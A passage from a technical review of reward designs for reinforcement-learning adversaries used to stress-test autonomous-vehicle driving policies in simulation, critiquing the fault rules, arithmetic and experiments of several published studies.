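The penalty for improbable actions could not prevent this. Missing the car carried a penalty of at least 10,000, whereas the most heavily penalised collision in the results had a penalty of 161. Any collision therefore scored better than none, and the penalty for improbable actions only determined which collision scored best. Once the tested car had braked in time, the only collisions left were those the pedestrian caused, and the pedestrian was not penalised for being hit. Koren and colleagues concluded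 that the search should count only collisions for which the car is responsible, and left this to future work.

### Counting only crashes after improper driving

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, made that change. Their program uses RSS to classify the tested car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper. If f is the share of improper steps in the episode, a collision counts as a failure only when

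f > f_crit

where f_crit is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A collision that counts earns 0, as before. If time runs out without one, the attacker receives −α − βf, where α and β are the large constants from the original reward and f replaces the distance to the pedestrian. The penalty for improbable actions remains, although Corso and colleagues use M itself instead of its logarithm.

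The sign in front of βf looks like a mistake. Corso and colleagues justify the term by assuming that episodes with more improper driving are more likely to end in a collision, so the attacker's penalty should shrink as f rises, but as printed it grows. A collision that counts is still the best outcome because the fixed penalty α is so large, but the printed term would steer the early search away from improper driving.

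Corso and colleagues compared the two rewards at a crossing with one pedestrian. After training, they sampled 1,000 action sequences from each attacker and recorded those that ended in a collision. Under the original reward, the tested car had behaved properly throughout in most collisions and was to blame for far fewer. Under the RSS reward, it behaved improperly at some point before every collision, usually for more than 25% of the time steps.

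In an example from the original reward, the car slows down and the pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. RSS required nothing more of the car, because only the pedestrian was closing the sideways gap. In an example from the RSS reward, the pedestrian steps out in front and the car does not stop, because of sensor errors that the search algorithm chose. "The tested car's fault" therefore covers its sensing as well as its driving decisions, and an engineer still has to find out which to repair.

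The share of improper steps also depends on where the episode starts. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero and both braking limits to 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s². A crossing pedestrian has almost no speed along the road, so for a car at 11.2 m/s the safe distance is 11.2²/(2 × 6.86), or about 9.1 m. In their 2020 description of this crossing, Koren and colleagues start the car 35 m away at that speed. If it never brakes, it spends about 26% of its approach inside the safe distance. If it started 70 m away and made the same mistake, that share would be only 13%, and a threshold of 20% would no longer count the crash. Corso and colleagues do not state which threshold they used. RSS has no such threshold, since a single failure to respond properly makes a car responsible.

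### A separate reward for variety

Adaptive stress testing also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Corso and colleagues addressed this with a second reward, which they did not combine with the fault rule. It replaces the 0 given for a failure with an amount proportional to the average distance between that failure's path and the paths of the best failures found so far. To compare two paths, the program divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments.

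They tried this with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the car behind. Each search returned 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward with variety |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the search kept finding failures in which a pedestrian approaches a car that has already stopped. With the variety term, it found ten failures of other kinds, such as the second car following too closely. But the pedestrian was still at fault in most of the results, so a variety term does not replace a fault rule.

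### The "socially acceptable" attacker

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Ford, call their highway attacker "socially acceptable", meaning that the tested car should be primarily responsible for the crashes, whether it hits the attacker or another car. They assign responsibility using a simplified version of RSS that considers only the last one-second step before the crash. If both cars are inside their lanes, the rear car is responsible and should have braked hard. If a car changing lanes hits another in the lane it is entering, the lane-changing car is responsible and should have abandoned the manoeuvre. The attacker's reward depends on which car was responsible and whether that car tried to avoid the crash in this way.

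| Responsible car | Made no evasive effort | Made an evasive effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car | +1 | +0.5 |
| Another car | −1 | −0.5 |

When two cars enter the same lane from opposite sides, they share responsibility, and the values shrink to ±0.8 and ±0.3. The attacker gets the highest reward when the tested car causes a crash without trying to avoid it, because Zhang and colleagues consider the decisions behind such crashes the most worth revising. The attacker also loses 0.05 per step, which encourages it to act quickly, and loses 1 if the tested car gets away.

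Zhang and colleagues ran the tested car for a million episodes in each setting and sorted the crashes into numbered codes. With ten environment cars, the crashes in codes 1 to 7 rose from 51 without an attacker to 1,829 with one. They describe all of these as crashes for which the tested car was responsible, but their table lists 657 of them under code 1, which they define as a crash for which the other car was responsible despite an evasive effort.

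| Environment cars | No attacker: tested car at fault | With attacker: tested car at fault | Of these, collisions with the attacker | With attacker: code 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 1,076 | 657 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 710 | 448 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 622 | 598 |

With ten cars, at-fault crashes therefore increased by a factor of 23, not 36. This is still a large effect. The tested car did not try to avoid 821 of the 1,172 crashes, and without an attacker it had no crashes of that kind in a million episodes.

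The attacker was involved in all but one of the 657 code 1 crashes, and its reward may explain why it kept causing them. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 0.05 per step adds up to about 0.5 over a long episode. An attacker with no chance of luring the tested car into a mistake therefore loses as much reward by causing a crash and braking at the last moment as it does by waiting, and less than it would by letting the tested car drive away soon. This explanation is tentative because the paper also lists a reward of −1 when the attacker crashes, without explaining how it fits with the other values.

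The paper does not report code 0, which covers crashes that were another car's fault and that this car did not try to avoid. So we don't know how often the attacker rammed the tested car.

### Not being at fault is different from not crashing

Most of the at-fault crashes in the table were collisions with the attacker, whereas Wachi's AirSim attacker seldom touched the car it caused to fail. This is because Wachi's attacker usually loses driving reward when it crashes, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker receives a reward of up to 1 for colliding with the tested car if the tested car is at fault.

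In the first section's worked example, the attacker was penalised for all its own crashes, so it had no incentive to provoke collisions with the tested car. A fault rule removes this problem, so the attacker can look for collisions that are the tested car's fault. Rear-end collisions are a common example.

However, neither version of the fault rule described here would reward a crash like the one in which Wachi's tested car hit a rock. Mobileye applies RSS only to situations with more than one road user and leaves out crashes into stationary objects.

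### How an attacker can avoid the blame

Zhang and colleagues assign responsibility for a crash using only its last step, so the attacker can earn a reward for a crash it caused by cutting in. Suppose the attacker moves into the tested car's lane 20 m ahead, completes the lane change and then brakes. By the time of the crash, both cars are inside their lanes, so the tested car is responsible as the rear car and the attacker collects its reward. Under full RSS the attacker would be responsible, because the danger began with its sideways movement. To account for when the danger began, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the attacker a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps.

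One of their examples shows how this can affect the results. The tested car is about to either hit the car in front or be hit by the one behind, and it hits the car in front. Its training penalised both crashes equally, so it gave the car no incentive to be hit from behind instead, which would not have been its fault. The crash counts as the tested car's fault, but an engineer would first want to know how the car got into that position and whether it could have avoided it.

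Full RSS also leaves an attacker plenty of freedom. A front car may brake as hard as b_max at any time, so an attacker can slam on its brakes with nothing ahead of it and remain blameless. Designers who object to this have to penalise particular manoeuvres as well. RSS can also excuse a car that enters a junction without priority, as long as it leaves the car with priority enough room to stop. If they collide, RSS can put all the blame on the car with priority. Mobileye acknowledges that people would often blame the other driver too, but accepts the rule because it wants its own cars to be cautious. Used as a reward, the same rule could give an attacker full credit for a crash after it runs a stop sign.

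A tested car can also drive badly without being to blame for a crash. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* acknowledges that human judgement includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". The fifth rule of RSS reflects this, but Corso and colleagues used only the rules on lengthwise and sideways distance. Their method can therefore classify a car as blameless even if it could easily have swerved or stopped earlier. Comparing the tested car with a careful reference driver is a more direct way to find such crashes.

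### How the parameters change the verdict

The formula for safe distance needs values for response time, acceleration and braking, and different values can reverse the verdict on the same behaviour. The table uses the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s and shows whether the tested car, 45 m behind the other, may keep its speed once the response time has passed.

| Parameters | Safe distance | Tested car at 45 m |
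|---|---|---|
| Original example | 56.5 m | must brake |
| Response time 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m | may keep its speed |
| b_min 6 instead of 4 m/s² | 36.3 m | may keep its speed |
| b_max 6 instead of 8 m/s² | 48.2 m | must brake |
| No limit on b_max | 81.5 m | must brake |
| Values of Corso and colleagues | 0 m | may keep its speed |

With the values in the last row, a car could drive one metre behind another at 72 km/h and still count as behaving properly under RSS, because the calculation would have both cars braking equally hard and the rear car reacting instantly. This did not affect the fault experiment, which had no car ahead, but the values would be unsuitable for testing a car in traffic. Corso and colleagues chose a response time of zero because their simulated car has no built-in delay, and they warn that the parameters affect which failures the search finds.

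Raising b_min shortens the safe distance, but it also requires the tested car to brake harder when it is too close. Suppose the car is 30 m behind, at the same speeds, and braking at 5 m/s². That is a proper response if b_min is 4 m/s², but not if it is 6 m/s², because the car is still too close and has to brake harder.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. With no limit on b_max, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were stopped, and traffic could not flow normally. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add that real braking depends on tyres, brake wear, slope and road surface. A distance that is safe on an icy hill would be much too long on flat, dry pavement. This is easier to handle in simulation, where engineers set the friction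 and brakes themselves and can choose parameters to match.

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula does not predict. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. For example, a rear car may be travelling at 30 m/s and brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with no response delay. The formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m, but the cars collide unless the gap is more than 12.5 m. If the gap is 7 m, the situation counts as safe until impact, so neither car has to respond and neither is responsible. An attacker rewarded through this formula would get nothing for the crash, even if the tested car had driven up far too fast behind a slow truck. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula for such cases.

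Engineers can check how much a result depends on the parameters by judging the recorded crashes again with other values, without further training. The best crashes to investigate first are those for which the tested car is responsible under every reasonable choice of values. This check cannot recover crashes that the attacker never looked for because they did not count under the values used in its training.

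## Hazard Arbitration Reward: penalising aggressive manoeuvres

In 2021 Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a test method called STARS. Its reward, the *Hazard Arbitration Reward*, penalises attackers for aggressive manoeuvres, whether or not a crash follows. This is simpler than applying a formal fault rule such as RSS. The idea is that if the attackers have driven calmly, a crash is probably the tested car's own mistake.

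### The reward and its arithmetic

All attackers have the same reward function. At each step an attacker receives the sum of three parts:

- a collision reward of 10 if the tested car collides with an attacker or a background vehicle, and otherwise 0;
- a penalty of −10.5 if the attacker changes lanes, or if it accelerates or brakes harder than a threshold λ, and otherwise 0;
- a small distance reward that speeds up training.

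Liu and colleagues give neither the value of λ nor the formula for the distance reward.

Without the distance reward, the penalty for one forbidden manoeuvre (10.5) is larger than the reward for a crash (10). An attacker that cuts in once and causes a crash therefore gets −0.5, whereas one that does nothing gets 0. Discounting makes the cut-in even less attractive, because the penalty comes before the crash. A forbidden manoeuvre would be worthwhile only if it raised the probability of a crash by more than 10.5/10 = 1.05, which is impossible. If the penalty were only 5, any lane change that raised the probability by more than 0.5 would be worthwhile.

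The penalty therefore works almost as a ban, but a lane change that made a crash certain could still give the attacker a net gain if it also added more than 0.5 in distance reward.

The number of attackers could matter too. Suppose two attackers each receive 10 for a crash, and one of them incurs a penalty of 10.5 for cutting in to cause it. The pair gains 20 − 10.5 = 9.5, but the one that cut in loses 0.5. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, each attacker maximises its own total, so neither has a reason to cut in. If the designers pooled the rewards, they would need a larger penalty for larger groups.

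Attackers lose nothing by crashing themselves. As with the highway attacker of Zhang and colleagues, they can let the tested car run into them.

### What the penalty leaves an attacker to do

An attacker has five actions: accelerate, decelerate, move left, move right or do nothing. At the start of training, an attacker that picks actions at random changes lanes 40% of the time and loses at least 4.2 reward per step on average. It presumably learns to stay in its lane long before it learns to cause crashes, which leaves it able to control only its speed.

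The attackers' starting positions make up for much of this. On the highway, the program turns the background cars nearest the tested car into attackers. On the roundabout, the attackers start on the ring that the tested car has to enter. They are close enough to get in the way by slowing slightly or keeping pace in the next lane.

On the merging road, one attacker starts in the merging lane. Liu and colleagues say it adjusts its speed and joins the main road at a suitable moment, but they do not explain how it avoids the penalty for changing lanes. Perhaps the simulator automatically steers cars from the end of the merging lane onto the main road, so the attacker only has to time its arrival. If merging requires a lane-change action, the attacker's total reward is negative even when the attack succeeds.

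The Hazard Arbitration Reward penalises some manoeuvres so heavily that the test leaves out much of what a good driver must handle. It penalises a lane change 60 m ahead of the tested car, which RSS can allow, as heavily as a cut-in 5 m ahead. It also penalises an attacker for braking hard to avoid a real obstacle. A driving policy that handles lawful lane changes or emergency stops badly could therefore do well in this test.

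The Hazard Arbitration Reward does not penalise all bad driving. An attacker can slow gently to a crawl on a highway or stay alongside the tested car to trap it. It can even run into the back of the tested car, provided it does not accelerate hard, because the collision reward as printed does not depend on which car hit the other. Liu and colleagues judge responsibility by common sense. The tested car is clearly at fault in the examples they illustrate, but they do not describe checking who was responsible in the other crashes.

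### One network for all the attackers

STARS trains its attackers with *multi-agent PPO*, a version of proximal policy optimisation for several agents. The training program runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, then estimates the *advantage* A of each action. This is the reward that followed the action minus the reward predicted by a second network, the value network. The program then makes actions more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

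PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. If u is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the program maximises the average of

min(u·A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps u between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, an action with an advantage of 2 contributes at most 2.4, and making it more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. This protects the policy from a misleading batch. The program also adds a small bonus for randomness, so that the attackers keep exploring. Unlike MADDPG, which FailMaker-AdvRL uses, PPO learns from fresh episodes instead of a large store of old ones.

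In STARS the attackers also *share parameters*, meaning one policy network drives them all and one value network evaluates them all. Each attacker feeds in its own observation, which contains the positions and velocities of the five nearest vehicles, so attackers in different places can behave differently at the same moment. Sharing suits STARS because its attackers, unlike those in FailMaker-AdvRL, all have the same reward.

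Sharing also lets every attacker learn from the others' experience. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares multi-agent PPO with and without sharing on ten maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark, and the shared version had the higher median win rate on all ten. The difference was tiny on the easiest maps, but on one hard map the shared version won 90.6% of its games and the separate version won 13.0%.

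### Results on three roads

Liu and colleagues ran their tests in a modified version of highway-env, a lightweight driving simulator. Its highway has four lanes in one direction, its merging road has two lanes and a merging lane, and its roundabout has a two-lane ring with entrances from four directions.

They attacked four driving policies. *Value iteration* reduces traffic to a finite number of states and calculates the best action for each, and *robust value iteration* does the same while allowing for uncertainty about what happens next. The other two, D3QN and PPO, learned by trial and error to avoid collisions and keep up their speed. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

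| Road | Attackers | Value iteration | Robust value iteration | D3QN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 47.88 | 47.06 | 13.64 | 1.86 |
| Highway | 2 | 76.08 | 74.55 | 27.75 | 2.32 |
| Highway | 3 | 72.75 | 85.49 | 58.24 | 3.67 |
| Merge | 1 | 20.20 | 32.30 | 6.84 | 0 |
| Merge | 2 | 77.18 | 81.41 | 13.03 | 3.23 |
| Merge | 3 | 87.98 | 90.33 | 30.99 | 4.21 |
| Roundabout | 1 | 12.56 | 13.11 | 8.55 | 1.58 |
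| Roundabout | 2 | 19.78 | 27.81 | 7.31 | 9.66 |
| Roundabout | 3 | 25.59 | 27.00 | 20.75 | 11.3 |

The two value-iteration policies were easy to defeat. Liu and colleagues explain that these policies approximate an infinite range of situations with a finite set, which makes many of their lane changes risky. An attacker only had to drive close by in a neighbouring lane.

The PPO policy was much harder to attack, and Liu and colleagues treat the attackers' success rates as a measure of robustness. But the attackers could hardly ever change lanes, so a low rate shows only that attackers with this restriction found few failures. They also report no crash rate for traffic without attackers, so the 1.86% on the highway may be no higher than the PPO policy's ordinary crash rate.

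The standard deviations are hard to interpret because the table gives neither their unit nor the number of runs. For two attackers against value iteration on the merging road, the table lists 77.18% with a standard deviation of 0.922. If 0.922 is a fraction, the spread is 92 percentage points, which is impossible for rates between 0 and 100% with that average. If it is in percentage points, every spread in the table is below one point. But chance alone would normally produce a larger spread than the 0.232 listed for the highway result of 47.88%, unless each test had about 46,000 episodes. So we can't tell how much the results would change if the attackers were trained again.

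### Did the attackers cooperate?

The attackers cooperate most clearly on the merging road, where the tested policy was D3QN. One attacker stays a suitable distance ahead of the tested car on the main road, while the other times its arrival from the merging lane. Together they induce the tested car to change lanes. If another vehicle is in the next lane and slightly behind, the tested car fails to anticipate the collision and hits it. Liu and colleagues argue that a single attacker could hardly ever cause this kind of collision.

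On the highway, two attackers drove in front of and beside the tested D3QN car, which crashed while trying to overtake between them. In other episodes, the attackers occupied the next lane while the tested car was following another vehicle, and the tested car failed to slow down and hit the vehicle ahead. The same trained attackers produced both kinds of crash, depending on where the cars started.

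Two attackers can have a higher success rate than one without cooperating, because they have two chances to cause a crash. If one attacker succeeds with probability p, at least one of two independent attackers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For the one-attacker tests, Liu and colleagues replaced an attacker with a background car, so the amount of traffic stayed the same. The formula gives a rough estimate of how often their two attackers would succeed if they acted independently.

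| Road and tested policy | One attacker | Two, if independent | Two, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, value iteration | 47.88% | 72.8% | 76.08% |
| Highway, D3QN | 13.64% | 25.4% | 27.75% |
| Merge, value iteration | 20.20% | 36.3% | 77.18% |
| Merge, robust value iteration | 32.30% | 54.2% | 81.41% |
| Merge, D3QN | 6.84% | 13.2% | 13.03% |

Two independent attackers would achieve most of the rise on the highway. The much larger rise against the value-iteration policies on the merging road suggests that the attackers there helped each other. Against D3QN on that road, the setting of the illustrated attack, two attackers did no better than independent attackers would, but three reached 30.99% against an expected 19.1%. The comparison is approximate because attackers in different starting positions do not have equal chances of success. Re-running the failed episodes with one attacker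 removed, as Wachi does, would test for cooperation more directly.

### Many crashes, but few kinds

Liu and colleagues say that their reward finds diverse failures because it does not prescribe any particular crash. Later work from Tsinghua, *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this claim. *AED* sorts crashes by whether the tested car was moving left, moving right or involved in a rear-end collision, and compares its method with VDARS, a 2024 method from largely the same group as STARS. In eleven of the twelve settings that *AED* and the STARS paper share, *AED*'s VDARS figures for the three crash types add up to the STARS success rates, within rounding, so the figures almost certainly come from the same experiments. The exception is D3QN on the roundabout with three attackers, where the STARS paper reports 20.75% and *AED* reports only zeros.

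With two attackers against value iteration on the highway, the 76.08% consists of 34.24% crashes while moving left, 39.56% while moving right and 2.28% rear-end collisions. Lane changes by the tested car account for 97% of the crashes. Against D3QN, there were no crashes while moving right, and only 7% of crashes were rear-end collisions. Crashes on the roundabout were more varied, and about half of those against robust value iteration were rear-end collisions.

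To find more kinds of crash, Qiu and colleagues train a separate group of attackers for each kind. The language model GPT-4o writes six candidate rewards for each group, and a person watches videos of the resulting attackers and chooses the best reward. The reward chosen for left lane changes still limits the attackers' steering and acceleration. Another model, trained on examples of wanted and unwanted crashes, penalises attackers that cause the wrong kind of crash.

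On the highway, with two attackers against value iteration, the groups trained to cause left, right and rear-end crashes succeeded in 100%, 95% and 60.56% of episodes respectively. No group exceeded 25% on the roundabout. Against robust value iteration on the roundabout, the group trained for rear-end crashes caused them in 3.33% of episodes, compared with 13.90% for the older general reward.

### The dual-modal driver model

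Wu, Chen and colleagues at Tongji University let cooperating attackers change lanes in *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model* (2025). They train one network with two driving modes. A car attacks when it is within 22.5 m of the tested car, ahead or behind, and no more than two lanes to the side. Otherwise it drives normally.

In both modes the car has an individual driving reward. It loses 3 if it causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise its reward depends on how close its following distance is to 15 m and on whether a lane change gives it more room ahead. It loses 0.1 for each lane change and a further 0.3 for an improper one, such as moving into a lane with another vehicle within 10 m ahead or behind.

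Attackers near the tested car also divide a shared reward equally among themselves. The shared reward depends on how much they reduce the tested car's space. For the lane on either side, it is

(d₀² − d₁²)/400

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances along the road from the tested car to the nearest vehicle in that lane, before and after the step. The term for the space ahead has the same form, but with 4,000 as the divisor. Closing a gap from 20 m to 10 m therefore earns 0.75 in a neighbouring lane and 0.075 ahead. Opening the gap again costs the same amount, so attackers gain little by moving back and forth. They receive nothing for the tested car's crash itself.

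These weights encourage cooperation. Suppose an attacker in the next lane cuts in, reducing the gap ahead of the tested car from 30 m to 10 m but widening the gap beside it from 10 m to 30 m. The first change adds 0.2 to the shared reward and the second subtracts 2, for a net change of −1.8. If a second attacker immediately takes the vacated place, the net change is +0.2. In one of the illustrated cases, which follows this pattern, an attacker cuts in from the second lane, another replaces it from the third lane, and the tested car collides with the replacement while trying to escape into the second lane.

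Wu and colleagues tested the model in CARLA on a four-lane highway with a slip road. Across 500 rounds with 15 other cars, they counted crashes involving the tested car and near-crashes, in which that car was less than half a second from a collision. One round could contain several of these events.

| Model driving the other cars | Crashes | Near-crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, a lane-changing model based on formulas | 62 | 67 | 129 |
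| An earlier learned model without attacks | 104 | 41 | 145 |
| Dual-modal driver model | 206 | 223 | 429 |

Wu and colleagues credit cooperation for the increase, but most of the attacks involved only one attacker. The shared reward was positive in 414 of the 429 events. Of those 414, 64.49% involved one attacker, 30.68% two and 4.83% three. A comparison with attackers trained to act alone would show how much cooperation added. The attackers were tested against the same policy they had trained against, a game-theoretic model of lane changing, so the results may not carry over to other driving software.

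Wu and colleagues also report that the traffic was more than 85% similar to recorded German highway traffic. This figure is based on two statistics, speed and time-to-collision during lane changes, and includes all the cars, most of which were not attacking at any given moment. The attackers could therefore drive quite unnaturally without affecting it much. A legal lane change in this set-up can also be very abrupt, since a car at 100 km/h covers the required 10 m in 0.36 seconds.

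The paper does not sort the crashes by fault. In the case with the replacement attacker, Wu and colleagues blame the tested car's planning because the attacker had crossed the lane marking first. Under Zhang and colleagues' highway rule, the two cars would share responsibility.

### Do personal driving goals rule out useful failures?

Liu and colleagues designed their reward partly in response to FailMaker-AdvRL. They object that a personal driving goal is too restrictive, and they point out that Wachi did not show attackers cooperating.

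Wachi's results count against the first objection. With two attackers in AirSim, the tested car failed in 6.9% of episodes under the mixed reward alone and in 84.5% under the full method. Both use the same personal reward, so the driving goal did not cause the low rate. However, these figures don't measure how many different failures the attackers found, and an attacker can reach a high rate by exploiting one fault repeatedly.

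The point about cooperation is better supported. One FailMaker attacker succeeded in 78.1% of episodes, so two independent attackers would be expected to succeed in about 95%, more than the 84.5% that Wachi reports for two. But the Tongji attackers also had a driving reward, including a penalty for their own crashes, and in 147 events two or three of them squeezed the tested car together. Unlike Wachi's, their driving reward did not tie them to a destination or a fixed path, which may have left them freer to cooperate.

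Liu and colleagues count leaving the road among the failures they want to find, but the Hazard Arbitration Reward gives attackers credit only for collisions with other vehicles. An attacker would therefore get no credit for the rock collision in Wachi's experiment. Liu and colleagues also did not train attackers without the penalty, or with Wachi's reward, for comparison. The two designs were tested against different driving policies, on different roads and in different simulators, so comparing their success rates would not show which one misses more faults. To find out, researchers would have to train both kinds of attacker against the same driving policy and count the distinct faults each one finds.

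## Attack-only rewards in CARLA, and a reward that adds driving quality

Wachi's personal reward and the Hazard Arbitration Reward both restrict what an attacker can do. To judge whether these restrictions are worthwhile, we need to know what attackers do without them. Several groups have trained such attackers in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets in which a policy can drive from camera images.

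### An adversarial car at a T-junction

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan placed three cars near a T-junction in CARLA. The two cars under test had to drive straight across, and the attacker's route turned left. Each car's policy received an 84 × 84 pixel image from a front camera and chose among nine steering, throttle and brake commands. They first trained the two tested policies without an attacker and froze them. They then trained an attacker against one of these policies with PPO, the algorithm behind the STARS attackers, and tested it against both. Their code, *MAD-ARL*, is public.

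They tried two rewards. At step t, the collision reward is

(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) + Fₜ/10 + 5(CVₜ + COₜ) + 0.05(IOₜ + IOLₜ)

and the off-road reward is the same without the collision term:

(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) + Fₜ/10 + 0.05(IOₜ + IOLₜ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is a distance. Sharif and Marijan call it the distance covered, but the sign makes sense only if it is the distance still to go, so that the first term rewards progress.
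- F is forward speed.
- CV and CO equal 1 during a collision with a vehicle or an object, and otherwise 0.
- IO and IOL equal 1 when the car is off the road at the junction or outside its lane, and otherwise 0.

The attacker is not penalised for crashing, and it may even be rewarded for crashes that do not involve the tested cars. The formula has no separate symbols for those cars, and Sharif and Marijan describe the attacker as learning to steer off the road itself. On that reading, the attacker earns 5 for driving into a wall, and the off-road reward does not depend on the tested cars. The reward then favours driving fast and, slightly, leaving the road. If F is in metres per second, a speed of 10 m/s earns 1 per step, 20 times as much as one off-road flag.

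The collision reward of 5 is small or large depending on whether a crash ends the episode. If the episode ends, an attacker moving at 10 m/s loses up to 100 in future speed reward, at the discount factor of 0.99 used in training. If the episode continues and the attacker collects 5 for every step in contact, the collision term outweighs all the others. Sharif and Marijan mention early stopping after collisions only briefly.

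The table shows the error rates of the two tested cars, with the first car's rate before the slash. Each rate is the share of a test episode during which the error occurred, averaged over 50 episodes of 2,000 steps, so a rate of 0.55 does not mean that the car crashed in 55% of episodes.

| Situation | Colliding with cars | Colliding with objects | Driving off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.28 |
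| Collision attacker | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.38 |
| Off-road attacker | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Collision attacker, tested cars retrained | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.21 |
| Off-road attacker, tested cars retrained | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.17 |

The off-road attacker did more harm than the collision attacker on every measure, although it received no reward for collisions. It also caused the first collision sooner, after about 14 seconds for each car, compared with 60 and 28 seconds.

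Sharif and Marijan then retrained the tested policies against each attacker. Retraining against the off-road attacker sharply reduced collisions with cars, but retraining against the collision attacker made them more frequent for both cars. They explain that these crashes were intentional and the tested cars could seldom recover from them, so the cars did not learn to avoid them. The first section described the same ramming problem in testing.

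### What 101 training episodes can support

Each attacker trained for 101 episodes, or 57,728 steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their highway attacker for about a thousand times as many episodes. But 101 episodes are enough to show that these two policies can fail at this junction, because a failure counts however briefly the attacker trained.

These results are not enough to rank the two rewards. The off-road attacker's average reward levelled off about halfway through training, but the collision attacker's fluctuated until the end, so that attacker may not have finished learning. Sharif and Marijan also report only one attacker for each reward, so another random seed might have reversed the order.

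The main weakness is the lack of a control, which more training would not fix. The tested policies had trained with each other but never with a third car at the junction, so any third car in the camera image might have confused them. This is more plausible because an attacker succeeded without being rewarded for their failures. Sharif and Marijan could have checked by adding an ordinary car driven by CARLA's autopilot. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection and add that the evaluation rests on a single observation with no baseline. They also call the reward binary, which is not quite right, because the attacker also earns reward for progress and speed.

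The effect of retraining is hard to isolate for a similar reason. The second tested car was off the road 28% of the time before any attacker appeared. Sharif and Marijan attribute such errors to the length of the tests, which ran for 2,000 steps, while training episodes had averaged about 490. Retraining then gave the policies 45% more practice. After retraining, both cars left the road less often with an attacker present than they had without one before retraining. Some of that improvement probably came from the extra practice alone.

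A companion benchmark, *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021), suggests that rankings of attackers can change from one junction to another, even after much longer training. The paper compares attackers trained with seven learning algorithms and lists 20 million training steps for them. Against one tested policy, the PPO attacker produced a car-collision rate of 0.35 at the four-way junction where it had trained and 0 at a T-junction. An attacker trained with IMPALA had rates of 0 and 0.15 at the same two junctions, so an engineer who tested at only one would have picked the wrong attacker for the other.

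The benchmark is also an example of how loosely authors use the term "zero-sum". The tested car loses 100 for a collision while the attacker gains 5, and both earn reward for speed and progress, yet Sharif and Marijan say that their attackers follow a zero-sum strategy.

### PAIN: a reward for head-on collisions

Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, also worked in CARLA. Their tested car had to drive a 1.4 km route, and the attacker started some distance ahead, facing it. The attacker's reward has six parts:

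- a reward for speed along the lane, less any speed across it;
- a reward for hitting the tested car, and a penalty for hitting anything else;
- a reward that grows as the attacker gets closer to the tested car;
- a reward for approaching the point where the tested car started;
- a penalty for straying too far from a planned path to that point;
- a penalty for sharp steering.

PAIN penalizes its attacker for hitting anything other than the tested car, using the same constant as the tested car's own crash penalty. The attacker therefore has a reason to avoid walls, unlike Sharif and Marijan's, but no reason to avoid the tested car. Gupta and colleagues reward high speed in the opposite direction because it does the most damage, and they leave traffic laws out of the simulation.

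### How the attacker exploited its reward

The last three parts of the reward prevent the attacker from driving in circles in the roadway at top speed and blocking the tested car's route, as it learned to do without them.

The formulas suggest why this could earn a high reward. With only the first three parts, the attacker needs to keep moving, avoid obstacles and be near the tested car. The tested car has to come down the road, so the attacker can wait for it in the middle. The speed term should have discouraged this. It is proportional to cos θ − sin θ, where θ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the lane, so it averages to zero over a full circle, while driving straight ahead would earn the full amount. Either the other two parts made up the difference, or the attacker trained with a simpler speed term that rewards speed in any direction, which Gupta and colleagues tried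 for the tested car.

Circling satisfied the reward but did not produce what the designers wanted. Gupta and colleagues note that it would have given the attacker a high hit rate but produced less varied training data. Someone choosing between attackers by hit rate alone might have picked the circling one.

Their solution discourages circling with the steering penalty and guides the attacker along a planned path. It also determines much of the attack in advance. The attacker approaches along that path from the front, so the test provides little evidence about cars that cut in, brake suddenly or emerge from a side road.

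Gupta and colleagues first trained the tested policy alone, then started both cars from copies of it and trained them together. In 100 trials against each policy, the attacker hit the original 22 times, the policy from 243,000 episodes of joint training 34 times, and the one from 353,000 episodes 28 times. Gupta and colleagues think the jointly trained policies were hit more often because the attacker had trained against them. With 100 trials, differences of this size could also be due to chance.

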